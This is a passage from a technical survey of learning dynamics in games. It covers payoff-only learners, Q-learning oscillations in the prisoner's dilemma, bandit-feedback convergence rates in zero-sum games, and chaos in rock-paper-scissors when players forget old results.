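| Play reaches a pure equilibrium and stays there, in every game that has one | Impossible with one remembered round, possible with two | Impossible, even in games without ties |
| Play is at a pure equilibrium at least $1-\epsilon$ of the time | Possible with two remembered rounds | Possible in two-player games and in games without ties, impossible in all games |
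| The record of joint play settles at an approximate Nash equilibrium | Possible with a finite number of remembered rounds | Possible in games without ties |
| Current strategies settle at an approximate Nash equilibrium | Impossible with a finite number of remembered rounds, possible with finite memory | Possible in games without ties, impossible in all games with finite memory |
| Current strategies are at an approximate Nash equilibrium at least $1-\epsilon$ of the time | Possible with finite memory | Possible |
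| The record of joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria | Possible | Possible |

Payoff-only players have the most trouble staying at a pure equilibrium. As Hart and Mas-Colell anticipated, players who can't see each other's moves probably have to keep experimenting even when they seem to be at an equilibrium, and every experiment takes them away from it. But Babichenko found that if payoff-only players know how many players there are, they can reach a pure equilibrium and stay there in every game without ties that has one.

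Most of the cases listed as possible in the table are slow random searches. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that even a mild requirement that players behave sensibly can rule them out. If players in Jordan's game must never choose the currently worse action, they have to play best replies, which don't converge.

### People who do not know the game

In *Learning in a black box* (2016), Heinrich Nax, Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Stuart West and Peyton Young studied how people learn from their own rewards alone. They used public goods games, in which members of a group decide how much to put into a common fund, the fund is multiplied by some factor, and the members share it equally. In a group of four with a factor of 1.6, each unit returns 0.4 to its contributor, so contributing nothing is best for the individual. With a factor of 6.4, each unit returns 1.6, so contributing everything is best. Some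 participants knew the rules. Others played a black-box version, in which they chose a number and received a payoff without knowing what the rest of their group had chosen or how it affected them.

In the black box, people were more likely to change their contribution after their payoff fell than after it rose, much like Young's content and discontent players. If raising their contribution had been followed by a higher payoff, they tended to raise it further, and if it had been followed by a lower payoff, they tended to cut it. Both habits persisted in people who had full information, and play approached the Nash equilibrium at about the same rate in both conditions.

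The missing information hurt the players very little in this game. But the game is easy, because each person has the same best action whatever the others do. The equilibrium therefore doesn't depend on anyone else's payoffs the way it does in Jordan's game.

### Learners with internal variables

None of the random searches is smooth. In 2005, Jeff Shamma and Gürdal Arslan showed that smooth uncoupled rules can reach the equilibrium of Jordan's game if each player's state includes internal variables in addition to its current strategy.

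The simplest extra variable is a running estimate of recent payoffs. If $p$ is an action's current payoff and $z$ is an estimate that follows it according to $\dot z = \lambda(p - z)$, then $\lambda(p-z)$ is roughly the rate at which the payoff is changing. A player can add $\gamma$ times this rate to $p$ to forecast the payoff $\gamma$ units of time ahead, then react to the forecast. The optimistic rules for zero-sum games do the same in discrete rounds.

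Suppose all three players in Jordan's game use gradient ascent with such forecasts, and their estimates follow the payoffs very quickly. Each of the patterns of displacement has an eigenvalue of

$$\frac{-\omega}{1+\gamma\omega},$$

where $\omega$ is one of the three cube roots of 1. Without forecasts ($\gamma = 0$) two of the patterns grow at the rate $\tfrac12$. With $\gamma = 1$ all three shrink at the rate $\tfrac12$. The players still don't know each other's payoffs, and they see less than the theorem allows, because each reacts only to its own stream of payoffs.

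Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that this works quite generally in games where each player's payoff is a sum over two-player games. If such a game has an isolated equilibrium in which everyone uses every action, some higher-order uncoupled rule converges to it from nearby starting points, and the same rule works in slightly different games. In their simulations of Jordan's game, one player with a forecast was enough while the other two used plain gradient ascent. Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, extended the result to general finite games and to payoff-only players.

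But no one rule works in every game. For any linear higher-order version of gradient ascent that converges in Jordan's game, multiplying player 1's payoffs by some positive number makes the equilibrium unstable, even though this doesn't change anyone's preferences. With $\gamma = 1$ in the example above, the equilibrium is stable only for factors between about 1/8 and 8. Below that range the players don't forecast far enough ahead, and above it they overreact to their own forecasts.

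The 2026 paper has an example that doesn't depend on scale. Four players have the same payoff matrices in two games. In one game, each faces the next player round a circle, and in the other, they play in two pairs. If the number of actions is even, and under some mild conditions, any smooth rules that are exponentially stable at the mixed equilibrium of one game are unstable at that of the other, so a player who can't tell whom it is facing can't know which rule to use. This happens because the two games' Jacobians differ by an odd number of column swaps, so their determinants have opposite signs, while stable matrices of the same size have determinants of the same sign.

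Some equilibria can also be hard to reach without an unstable learning rule. In a game where two players each earn 1 if they show the same side of a coin and 0 otherwise, there are two pure equilibria and a mixed one, at which each player shows Heads half the time. Toonsi and Shamma proved that linear higher-order gradient rules can keep the players at the mixed equilibrium only if the rule is internally unstable. Even in the simple task of learning against fixed payoffs, the internal variables of such a rule can grow without limit, and the player may never settle on the better action. Failing to reach the mixed equilibrium is a small loss in this game, since each player earns twice as much at either pure equilibrium.

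### An impossibility that does not come from missing information

Jason Milionis, Christos Papadimitriou, Georgios Piliouras and Kelly Spendlove (2023) proved in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that for some games, no continuous rule that maps the players' current strategies to their next ones converges to the set of Nash equilibria from every starting point. This is true even if every player knows every payoff.

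The argument is about the shape of the set of equilibria. A game of Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens shows the idea:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Middle | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Top is always a best reply for Row. Middle is equally good only if Column never plays Left, and Bottom only if Column never plays Right. Left is always a best reply for Column. Centre is equally good only if Row never plays Top, and Right only if Row never plays Bottom. The equilibria therefore form six line segments, which join in a closed loop from Top–Left to Top–Right, Middle–Right, Middle–Centre, Bottom–Centre, Bottom–Left and back to Top–Left.

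The set of all pairs of mixed strategies, however, is a solid shape without holes. If every path ended up on the loop, and paths near the loop stayed near it, the dynamics would continuously shrink the solid shape onto a ring. That is impossible, just as a disc can't be shrunk onto its own rim without tearing. The theorem's notion of convergence includes the condition that paths near the loop stay near it, so tiny nudges can't send players who are at an equilibrium on a long detour before they return.

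A loop of equilibria depends on exact ties between payoffs, and a small change in the payoffs usually breaks it. But a band of approximate equilibria around the loop survives small changes. Milionis and colleagues therefore also proved that, for a set of games that random payoffs would land in with positive probability, no such rule converges to the approximate equilibria if the tolerance is small enough. The theorem covers only continuous rules whose state is the current strategies, so it doesn't apply to the random searches, which jump, or to rules with memory.

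### How long uncoupled players need

Players who can search have another problem, which does come from missing information. Each player can mark the cells of the payoff table where its own action is a best reply, and a pure equilibrium is a cell that every player has marked. But the players can't see each other's marks, so they have to exchange information, which they can do only through their moves.

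In the worst case, two parties with private lists must exchange a number of bits proportional to the length of the lists to find an item that is on both. Two players with 1,000 actions each have a table of a million cells. Each move conveys at most about 10 bits, so a round conveys at most about 20. Ignoring constants, the players need about 50,000 rounds, whatever rule they follow. With $n$ players and two actions each, the table has $2^n$ cells and a round conveys at most $n$ bits. Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour proved in 2010 that the number of rounds needed to reach either a pure equilibrium or an exact mixed one grows exponentially with the number of players.

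Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein showed in 2017 that the communication needed to find an approximate Nash equilibrium also grows exponentially with the number of players. With two players, they showed that it grows as a power of the number of actions. A year later, Mika Göös and Rubinstein showed that this power is nearly 2, so in the worst case two players must exchange almost as much information as the whole payoff table contains. By contrast, the bound that Talebi quotes for approximate correlated equilibria grows only slightly faster than the number of players.

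These bounds count bits, not computing steps, so they hold even if players have unlimited computing power, and they don't depend on any unproved assumption. They don't hold if players know all the payoffs, because each player could then work out the same equilibrium in private and play it in the first round.

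## Q-learning in the prisoner's dilemma when players see only their own rewards

The prisoner's dilemma is easier for players who know only their own payoffs than Jordan's game, where each player's equilibrium strategy depends on somebody else's payoff. If the other player cooperates with probability $y$, cooperation earns $3y$ and defection earns $5y + (1-y) = 1 + 4y$, so defection earns $1 + y$ more whatever the other player does. A player can learn this from its own rewards by trying both actions. Young's trial-and-error learners would find it by random search. Cross learning and Q-learning instead make a small adjustment after each reward, and Q-learners can fail to converge even in this game.

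### Cross learning

John Cross proposed his rule in 1973 as a model of economic behaviour. A player who takes action $a$ and earns $u$, on a scale from 0 to 1, raises the probability of $a$ by a fraction $\alpha u$ of its distance from 1 and shrinks the other probabilities in proportion. On average, this changes each probability by $\alpha$ times its rate of change in the replicator equation. For example, if the prisoner's dilemma payoffs are divided by 5 to fit the scale and both players cooperate half the time, Row earns 0.3 on average when it cooperates and raises its probability of cooperating by $0.15\alpha$. When it defects, it earns 0.6 and lowers that probability by $0.3\alpha$. Each happens half the time, so the probability falls by $0.075\alpha$ per round on average.

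Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved in 1997 that Cross learners follow this equation in the limit of small steps, and Bloembergen and colleagues treat their result as the founding link between reinforcement learning and evolutionary game theory. Under the equation, both players' cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma falls from 50 per cent to 1 per cent in about 2,000 rounds if $\alpha$ is 0.01. This applies both to Cross learners and to players with full feedback who use multiplicative weights.

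Cross learners don't need the payoffs of the actions they didn't take because of how often they reinforce each action. A player reinforces action $a$ only in the rounds when it takes it, which happens with probability $x(a)$, the factor in front of the bracket in the replicator equation.

With large steps, the missing payoffs can change the outcome. Any payoff above zero reinforces the action that earned it, even if the other action would have earned more, so both players can end up cooperating permanently by chance. If each player starts out equally likely to cooperate or defect, the chance that both cooperate in every round forever is about 1.8 per cent with a step of 0.5 and about three in a billion with a step of 0.1. Two players with full feedback could not get stuck this way, since they would see in every round that defection was worth more.

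### Q-learning with Boltzmann choice

Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(a)$ of the value of each action. With Boltzmann choice, the player turns these values into probabilities using the quantal response formula. In a game without states, each round has three steps:

1. The player draws an action with probabilities $x(a) = e^{Q(a)/\tau} / \sum_b e^{Q(b)/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the exploration temperature.
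2. It receives a reward $r$.
3. It updates the value of the action it took, and leaves the other values as they were:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_b Q(b) - Q(a)\right].$$

The target $r + \gamma\max_b Q(b)$ is the reward plus what the player expects to earn later, discounted by $\gamma$. Each update moves the value a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to the target, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

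For example, let both values start at 0, with a learning rate of 0.01, a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0.8. If both players cooperate in the first round, Row's value of cooperation becomes 0.03 and its probability of cooperating rises to 50.7 per cent. If Row then defects while Column cooperates, the target is $5 + 0.8 \times 0.03 = 5.024$, the value of defection becomes 0.05, and Row's probability of cooperating falls to 49.5 per cent.

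*Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) shows that the discount factor $\gamma$ makes a large difference when both players are learning, even though the game has no states. Against an opponent whose strategy is fixed, the values settle at $u(a) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\max_b u(b)$, so discounting adds the same constant to every action. For example, against a player who always defects, the values of cooperation and defection are 0 and 1 without discounting, and 4 and 5 at $\gamma = 0.8$. The difference is 1 in both cases, so at temperature 1 the player cooperates 27 per cent of the time. Some researchers therefore set $\gamma$ to zero in games without states. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss keep it because it is part of the original algorithm and can represent a player's belief that the game will continue.

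### The usual equation and its hidden assumption

In 2003 Karl Tuyls and colleagues derived a differential equation for Boltzmann Q-learning. Suppose that in every round, each value moves towards its expected target:

$$\dot Q(a) = \alpha\left[u(a) + \gamma\max_b Q(b) - Q(a)\right].$$

Differentiating the choice formula gives $\dot x(a) = \frac{x(a)}{\tau}\big[\dot Q(a) - \sum_b x(b)\dot Q(b)\big]$. The term with $\gamma$ is the same for every action, so it cancels. The choice formula also gives each value as $\tau \ln x(a)$ plus a constant, and the constant cancels too. This leaves

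$$\dot x(a) = \frac{\alpha}{\tau}\,x(a)\,[u(a)-\bar u] \;-\; \alpha\,x(a)\Big[\ln x(a) - \sum_b x(b)\ln x(b)\Big].$$

The first term is the replicator equation. The second is an entropy term, which pushes the probabilities towards an even mix. If both players cooperate 10 per cent of the time at temperature 1, the first term lowers the probability of cooperating by $0.099\alpha$ per round and the second raises it by $0.198\alpha$, so they cooperate more. The two terms balance at a quantal response equilibrium, which in the prisoner's dilemma means

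$$x = \frac{1}{1+e^{(1+x)/\tau}}.$$

At temperature 1 the solution is $x \approx 0.227$. According to the equation, players near this point more than halve their distance from it every 100 rounds if the learning rate is 0.01, so they should settle within a few hundred rounds.

But the derivation assumes that the player updates every value in every round, and a Q-learner updates only the value of the action it took. On average, the value of action $a$ therefore moves at the rate

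$$\dot Q(a) = \alpha\, x(a)\left[u(a) + \gamma\max_b Q(b) - Q(a)\right].$$

The factor $x(a)$ helps Cross learners, but here it makes each value update at its own speed. A player who cooperates once in a hundred rounds updates the value of defection 99 times as often as the value of cooperation. The discount factor and the starting level of the values no longer cancel. Two players with the same probabilities can later behave differently, so a model must track all four values.

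Michael Kaisers and Tuyls pointed out the discrepancy in 2010, but Goll and colleagues list several later papers that use the equation for Q-learning without mentioning it. In *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2025) object more broadly that replicator equations leave out exploration, randomness and bootstrapping (updating one estimate using another, as the $\gamma$ term does). They recommend measuring stability on the learners' actual random runs.

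### Two rules that do follow the equation

Kaisers and Tuyls changed the algorithm rather than the equation. Their frequency-adjusted Q-learning makes larger updates for rarer actions. It multiplies the learning rate $\alpha$ by $\beta/x(a)$, up to a maximum of 1, where $\beta$ is a small constant and $x(a)$ is the probability of taking action $a$. If $\beta$ is 0.05, a player who takes an action half the time updates its value at a tenth of the full learning rate, while a player who takes it 5 per cent of the time uses the full rate. Both values then move at an average speed of $0.05\alpha$. For actions taken less than 5 per cent of the time, the correction is incomplete because of the cap. Bloembergen and colleagues report proofs that frequency-adjusted Q-learning converges in two-player games with two actions each. The algorithm needs no extra information, because a player knows its own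 probabilities.

Batch Q-learning gets the same result by keeping both players' strategies fixed for $K$ rounds, averaging the rewards of each action, and then updating all the values at once. With a large batch, each player tries both actions many times and can estimate both expected payoffs well, much as if it had full feedback. The update is then multiplicative weights with a step of $\alpha/\tau$, applied to the payoffs $u(a) - \tau\ln x(a)$. Wolfram Barfuss found that the equation matches batch learning well when $K$ is between about 1,000 and 10,000, but not when it is much smaller. At $K = 1{,}000$, 500 updates take 500,000 rounds. The players must also change their strategies at the same time, as in regret testing.

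### Two million rounds of apparent cooperation

Goll and colleagues ran plain Q-learning with no such correction, using the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, a learning rate of 0.01, a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0.8. In one run the players started with cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, set by initial Q-values between −1.1 and 1.1. They soon appeared to settle on mutual cooperation and stayed there for about two million rounds. Then one player's cooperation collapsed, and after another long pause both players' cooperation probabilities began to oscillate and never stopped. In a run that started at 0.5 and 0.48, the players skipped the cooperative phase and began to oscillate after about 70,000 rounds. For both starts, the older equation predicts a cooperation probability of 0.227 within a few hundred rounds.

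These are single runs, and the timing depends on chance. But Goll and colleagues built a deterministic model by putting the factor $x(a)$ back into the average update, and this model goes through the same phases.

The cooperative phase lasts so long because the players almost never defect and so learn the value of defection slowly. While both cooperate, each player's estimate of the value of cooperation rises towards $3/(1-0.8) = 15$. The value of defection should be $5 + 0.8 \times 15 = 17$, but a player updates its estimate of that value only when it defects. If that estimate is still 3 when the estimate for cooperation reaches 15, the player defects about once in 160,000 rounds, and each defection raises the estimate by only 0.14. Defections become more frequent as the gap between the two estimates closes, but closing it takes well over a million rounds.

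Cooperation of this kind isn't stable the way grim trigger is, because these players don't remember the last round and so can't punish defection. If an outsider who always defects replaced one of them, the remaining learner would take about 530 rounds to start defecting one time in ten, and the outsider would earn almost 5 per round in the meantime. A later section covers Q-learners that do remember the last round.

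The starting values also matter. When Goll and colleagues set them around 25, the most a player could earn by getting 5 forever, the long pauses disappeared. Each action then does worse than expected at first, so its value falls and the player switches to the other one, and both values get regular updates. The oscillations remained, however. With a discount factor of zero, they disappeared and play settled near 0.227 from every starting point tried.

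### Why the learners oscillate

In the run that started at 0.5 and 0.48, defection earns more, so both players' values of defection rise faster than their values of cooperation, and player 2 happens to reach almost complete defection first. Player 1's values then move towards 4 for cooperation and 5 for defection, which makes it cooperate 27 per cent of the time. Player 2's values should move towards 9.1 for cooperation and 10.4 for defection. Its value of defection gets there quickly, but it hardly ever cooperates, so its value of cooperation lags far behind, which accounts for the long pause before the oscillations.

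Eventually player 2's value of cooperation catches up and player 2 cooperates more, which raises player 1's rewards. Both of player 1's values should rise by similar amounts, but player 1 defects more often than it cooperates, so its value of defection rises first and it almost stops cooperating. Without the rewards from player 1's cooperation, player 2's value of defection drops quickly while its value of cooperation hardly moves, so it starts cooperating much more. The players have swapped roles, and the cycle repeats with a shorter period.

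A high discount factor amplifies this. Suppose player 2 goes from never cooperating to cooperating 10 per cent of the time. Player 1's reward from defection rises from 1 to 1.4, and its reward from cooperation rises from 0 to 0.3. With a discount factor of 0.8, player 1's values should eventually rise from 5 to 7 for defection and from 4 to 5.9 for cooperation, so the gap between them should widen only from 1 to 1.1. But at first the value of defection rises 3.6 times as fast as the value of cooperation, so the gap grows much more than it should and player 1 overreacts.

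The point at which this feedback prevents convergence follows from a short calculation. Let $c$ and $d$ be the distances of one player's values of cooperation and defection from their equilibrium levels, and suppose the other player's distances are exactly opposite, $-c$ and $-d$. At equilibrium each player cooperates with probability $p = 0.227$ and defects with probability $q = 0.773$. Raising the gap $c - d$ by a small amount raises the probability of cooperating by $s = pq = 0.175$ times that amount. The other player's cooperation therefore changes by $-s(c-d)$, which changes the reward from cooperation by 3 times as much and the reward from defection by 4 times as much. On average,

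$$\dot c = \alpha p\,[-3s(c-d) + \gamma d - c], \qquad \dot d = \alpha q\,[-4s(c-d) - (1-\gamma)d].$$

The two eigenvalues of this system add up to

$$\alpha\,[\,q(4s - 1 + \gamma) - p(1+3s)\,] \approx \alpha\,(0.773\gamma - 0.577),$$

and their product is positive. Small displacements therefore die out if $\gamma$ is below about 0.746 and grow if it is above. Goll and colleagues found the same threshold, near 0.75, by calculating the eigenvalues of the full model numerically. If the player updated both values in every round, $p$ and $q$ would disappear from in front of the brackets and the sum would be $\alpha(\gamma + s - 2)$, which is negative for every discount factor below 1. So the equilibrium is unstable only because the two values move at different speeds.

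At the threshold, the model goes through a supercritical Neimark–Sacker bifurcation: the equilibrium stops attracting nearby paths, and a small limit cycle appears around it and attracts them instead. Two players with identical values still converge in the deterministic model, but any difference between them leads to the cycle, and random play always creates differences. Above about 0.95, paths leave the equilibrium without spiralling. At 0.97, players who both start at 90 per cent cooperation stay at almost complete cooperation for longer than any feasible simulation, although this state is not an equilibrium of the model.

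The threshold also depends on the temperature. By the same calculation, it is about 0.64 at a temperature of 0.3. At a temperature of 10, there is no threshold below 1, because players cooperate 46 per cent of the time and update both values almost equally often.

Players who see only their own rewards can avoid the oscillation by ignoring the future, exploring more, or adjusting each update for how often they play the action. Full feedback would also prevent it, since the players could update the values of both actions in every round. Goll and colleagues regard the corrections as treating a symptom, since each player's environment still changes as the other learns. They note that similar problems can appear without discounting in other games, such as public goods games with many players.

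### The unavoidable cost in zero-sum games

In zero-sum games, players who see only their own rewards also face the $T^{-1/4}$ limit on how fast their current strategies can converge, whatever rule they use. Fiegel and colleagues proved it with games in which Row loses a point with the following probabilities, and Column wins it:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| Bottom | 1/3 | 2/3 |

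Column should play Left half the time whatever $\varepsilon$ is. Row should play Top with probability $1/(2-6\varepsilon)$, which is 0.588 if $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 0.435 if $\varepsilon = -0.05$. Row therefore has to learn the sign of $\varepsilon$ from its own results.

If Column plays Left with probability $\tfrac12 + \delta$, Row's chance of losing with Top differs by $4\delta\varepsilon$ between the two games. Detecting a difference of $\Delta$ in a probability takes about $1/\Delta^2$ rounds, ignoring constants. If Column always plays Left and $|\varepsilon| = 0.05$, the difference is 0.1 and Row needs about 100 rounds. If Column plays Left 60 per cent of the time, the difference is 0.02 and Row needs about 2,500. If Column plays its equilibrium strategy, the difference is zero, so Row cannot distinguish the games however many rounds they play.

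Suppose both players must keep their exploitability below $f$. Then $\delta$ can be no larger than about $f$, and Row must be able to detect an $\varepsilon$ of about that size. This means detecting a difference of order $f^2$, which takes about $1/f^4$ rounds. After $T$ rounds, $f$ is therefore at least about $T^{-1/4}$.

The players can do somewhat better if only the average exploitability over many runs matters. They can explore with very different strategies in a fraction $f$ of the rounds and play their best estimates in the rest. Exploring adds about $f$ to the average exploitability, and the $fT$ informative rounds leave an error of $(fT)^{-1/2}$. These two terms are equal at $f = T^{-1/3}$, and Fiegel and colleagues proved that no rule can improve on this $T^{-1/3}$ rate either. The players have to explore in the same rounds, so they share a random number before the game starts.

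It took longer to reach the $T^{-1/4}$ rate without such coordination. Yang Cai and colleagues proved a rate of $T^{-1/8}$ in 2023, and Cai and colleagues improved it to $T^{-1/5}$ in 2025 by adding payoff estimates to their averaging method. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) then gave a rule that reaches $T^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, in every round with high probability. The players don't need to communicate or know how long the game will last.

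The rule adds a penalty to each player's payoff, called a log-barrier, that grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero. Its main advantage is that it limits the effect of the noise in payoff-only players' estimates, which are huge for rare actions. With the penalty, one estimate changes an action's probability by at most about the step size times that probability. The penalty also pulls play away from the equilibrium, much as the entropy term does for Q-learners, so Fiegel and colleagues shrink it over time in proportion to $t^{-1/4}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. They shrink the step size faster, in proportion to $t^{-3/4}$. The remaining random error is about the square root of the ratio of step size to penalty, $\sqrt{t^{-1/2}} = t^{-1/4}$.

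In *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics*, Maiti, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach the same rate for players who choose from a continuous set, such as amounts of a resource. Each player learns the exact payoff of the strategy it chose instead of the result of one random draw, which makes it harder to estimate what other strategies would have earned. The player spends about half its rounds on its current strategy and half on slightly changed versions of it, and learns from the differences.

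Seeing the other player's moves removes most of the slowdown, though learning from them is still hard. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* that players often have to play bad combinations of actions to find out whether a good one is an equilibrium. In their example, one pair of actions has an exploitability of $2\varepsilon$, but the players can find $\varepsilon$ only by playing pairs with an exploitability of $1+\varepsilon$. Their rule again uses a log-barrier to keep a small probability on every action, and it recalculates the strategies only when the number of rounds has doubled. It converges at a rate of $T^{-1/2}$.

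*Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) improved the dependence on the number of actions $d$, giving a rate of about $\sqrt{d/T}$. A single player looking for the best of $d$ actions in a fixed environment can't do better. So in the worst case, players who see each other's moves can reach equilibrium about as fast as a single player can find the best action.

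The next table sets these rates against those for full feedback. It ignores constants, logarithmic factors and the number of actions.

| What a player sees after each round | Exploitability of average strategies | Exploitability of strategies in use | Rounds until the strategies in use reach 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expected payoff of every action | $1/T$ | $1/T$ | 100 |
| Its own reward and the other's move | $T^{-1/2}$ | $T^{-1/2}$ | 10,000 |
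| Its own reward, with exploitability averaged over many runs | $T^{-1/2}$ | $T^{-1/3}$ | 1 million |
| Its own reward, with a guarantee for almost every run | $T^{-1/2}$ | $T^{-1/4}$ | 100 million |

Games with states pose the same problem as Q-learning, because the value of an action depends on estimates of later rewards, and those change as both players learn. Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, studied players who see the state, their own actions and their own payoffs. Each player holds its value estimates fixed until the players have visited every state at least once, so that even the strategies in rarely visited states can adjust. During this time, it keeps a separate running average of the targets. It then moves its value estimates towards that average by a small, capped amount, and if they are still far from it, the player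 reduces the log-barrier penalty more slowly.

The strategies the players use converge at a rate of $T^{-1/4}$, while the best earlier rule of this kind converges slightly slower than $T^{-1/9}$. Ignoring constants, reaching an exploitability of 0.1 takes 10,000 rounds instead of more than a billion. The result holds only for zero-sum games in which the players can expect to reach every state from every other within a limited time, whatever strategies they use.

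## Rock-paper-scissors and random games when players forget old results

The Q-learners of the last section oscillated because they updated the values of rare actions too slowly. Suppose instead that every player learns after each round what all of its actions would have earned, but gives old results less and less weight. This forgetting loses information about the players' own payoffs, but it helps them converge in many games.

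Each player keeps a score for every action, which economists call its attraction, and turns the attractions into probabilities with the quantal response formula:

$$Q_{t+1}(a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_t(a) + u_t(a), \qquad x_t(a) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_t(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q_t(b)}}.$$

The memory loss $\alpha$ sets how fast old payoffs fade. At $\alpha = 0.01$, a payoff from 69 rounds ago counts half as much as a new one. The intensity of choice $\beta$ sets how strongly the player favours actions with high attractions. Without memory loss, the rule is multiplicative weights with a step size of $\beta$.

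If an action earns $u$ in every round, its attraction levels off at $u/\alpha$. Players whose strategies have stopped moving therefore choose each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta u(a)/\alpha}$, which is a quantal response equilibrium with exploration temperature $\tau = \alpha/\beta$. A player who forgets quickly can't build up a strong preference for any action, and so plays like one who explores a lot.

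For small steps, and with time measured in units of $1/\beta$ rounds, the path to that point follows the equation that Tuyls and colleagues derived for Q-learning:

$$\dot x(a) = x(a)\Big[u(a) - \bar u - \tau\Big(\ln x(a) - \sum_b x(b)\ln x(b)\Big)\Big].$$

The equation fits these players, who update every attraction in every round, but it doesn't quite fit learners who see only their own rewards. At $\tau = 0$ it reduces to the replicator equation.

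### Rock-paper-scissors when ties pay

In 2002 Sato, Akiyama and Farmer studied rock-paper-scissors with a payoff for ties, $r$ for Row and $c$ for Column:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | $r$, $c$ | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Paper | 1, −1 | $r$, $c$ | −1, 1 |
| Scissors | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | $r$, $c$ |

If $r$ and $c$ lie between −1 and 1, the equilibrium is still to choose each action a third of the time. The game is zero-sum if $c = -r$.

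In *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, Sato and Crutchfield (2002) review the case without forgetting. Each player has two free probabilities, so the state of play has four dimensions, and the conserved quantity of zero-sum games confines each path to a three-dimensional surface. If the payoff for a tie is zero, the motion is regular. Each path winds around a doughnut-shaped surface and is predictable, though it may never exactly repeat.

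When ties have nonzero payoffs, paths can be chaotic within the three dimensions available to them. With $r = 0.5$ and $c = -0.5$, some starting points lead to regular paths and others to chaotic ones. For example, when Column starts with 10 per cent Rock, 20 per cent Scissors and 70 per cent Paper, the path is regular if Row starts with 30, 5.4 and 64.6 per cent, in the same order, and chaotic if Row starts with 5, 35 and 60 per cent. Both starts have a summed KL distance from equilibrium of 0.744, which stays constant along each path.

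The standard test for chaos is whether the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which a tiny gap between two runs grows, is positive. Each player's average strategy still converges to the equilibrium mix when play is chaotic, as it does when play cycles.

When both players forget old results, their paths can no longer keep a constant distance from equilibrium. Sato and Crutchfield measured volume in the space of log-ratios between a player's probabilities, and showed that forgetting shrinks any region at a steady rate, about 4 per cent per round with three actions and $\alpha = 0.01$ for both players. A region of starting points therefore collapses onto an attractor, which can be a single point, a closed loop or a more complicated set of zero volume.

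Sato and Crutchfield found that with $r = 0.5$ and $c = 0.025$ the players approach a limit cycle. With $c = -0.365$ they approach a chaotic attractor, on which paths spread apart in one direction while they contract faster in others. Physicists call this dissipative chaos. Unlike in the chaos without forgetting, play reaches the same attractor from a range of starting points. Near $c = -0.5$, where the game is almost zero-sum, the players can settle at the equilibrium. When Sato and Crutchfield varied $c$ from −1 to 1, they found a positive Lyapunov exponent over a significant part of the range.

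A short calculation shows why the sum of the tie payoffs matters. Close to the centre, a change in one player's mix alters the other's payoffs by an amount that depends on the matrix, and forgetting pulls both players back at the rate $\tau$. For small tie payoffs, the fastest-growing displacement changes at a rate of about

$$\frac{|r+c|}{6} - \tau.$$

The centre therefore attracts nearby paths only if the temperature is above about 0.087 in the limit-cycle example and 0.022 in the chaotic one. With an intensity of choice of 1, a memory loss of 0.01 gives a temperature of 0.01, which is too low in both examples.

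### How much forgetting is enough

In zero-sum games any amount is enough in the small-step limit. Let $x^*$ and $y^*$ be the players' quantal response strategies and $D$ the summed KL distance from them. Differentiating $D$ as for the replicator equation gives

$$\dot D = (x-x^*)^\top (A + B^\top)(y-y^*) \;-\; \tau \sum_{\text{players}} \sum_a \big(x(a)-x^*(a)\big)\big(\ln x(a) - \ln x^*(a)\big),$$

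where $A$ and $B$ are Row's and Column's payoff matrices, each with the player's own actions in the rows, and the sum runs over both players' strategies. In a zero-sum game $A + B^\top$ is zero, so the first term vanishes. Every product in the second term is positive or zero, because the logarithm rises with $x$. So $D$ falls until the players reach equilibrium, and at least as fast as $e^{-\tau t}$. At $\tau = 0.01$ it halves at least every 69 units of time. This rules out both the regular orbits and the chaos in rock-paper-scissors with $c = -r$, however slowly the players forget.

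In other games the first term can push the players outwards. Its size is at most $\sigma$ times the product of the two players' distances, where $\sigma$ is the largest factor by which $A + B^\top$ can stretch a vector. For two players, the second term wins whenever

$$\tau > \tfrac12\sigma.$$

Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024) proved this condition as part of a result for networks in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*. They call $\sigma$ the intensity of identical interests, since it is zero in a zero-sum game and large when both players want the same outcomes. In rock-paper-scissors $\sigma = |r+c|$, so the players converge from every starting point if $\tau > |r+c|/2$. This threshold is three times the local one because the proof must also cover strategies far from the centre, where forgetting pulls less strongly.

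A cruder condition covers every game with any number of players. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, proved that $n$ players converge to a unique quantal response equilibrium if

$$\tau > L\,(n-1),$$

where $L$ is the most that one other player's change of action can alter the payoff of any action. With enough exploration, players hardly respond to payoffs, so each reacts to the others less strongly than it returns to its own resting mix.

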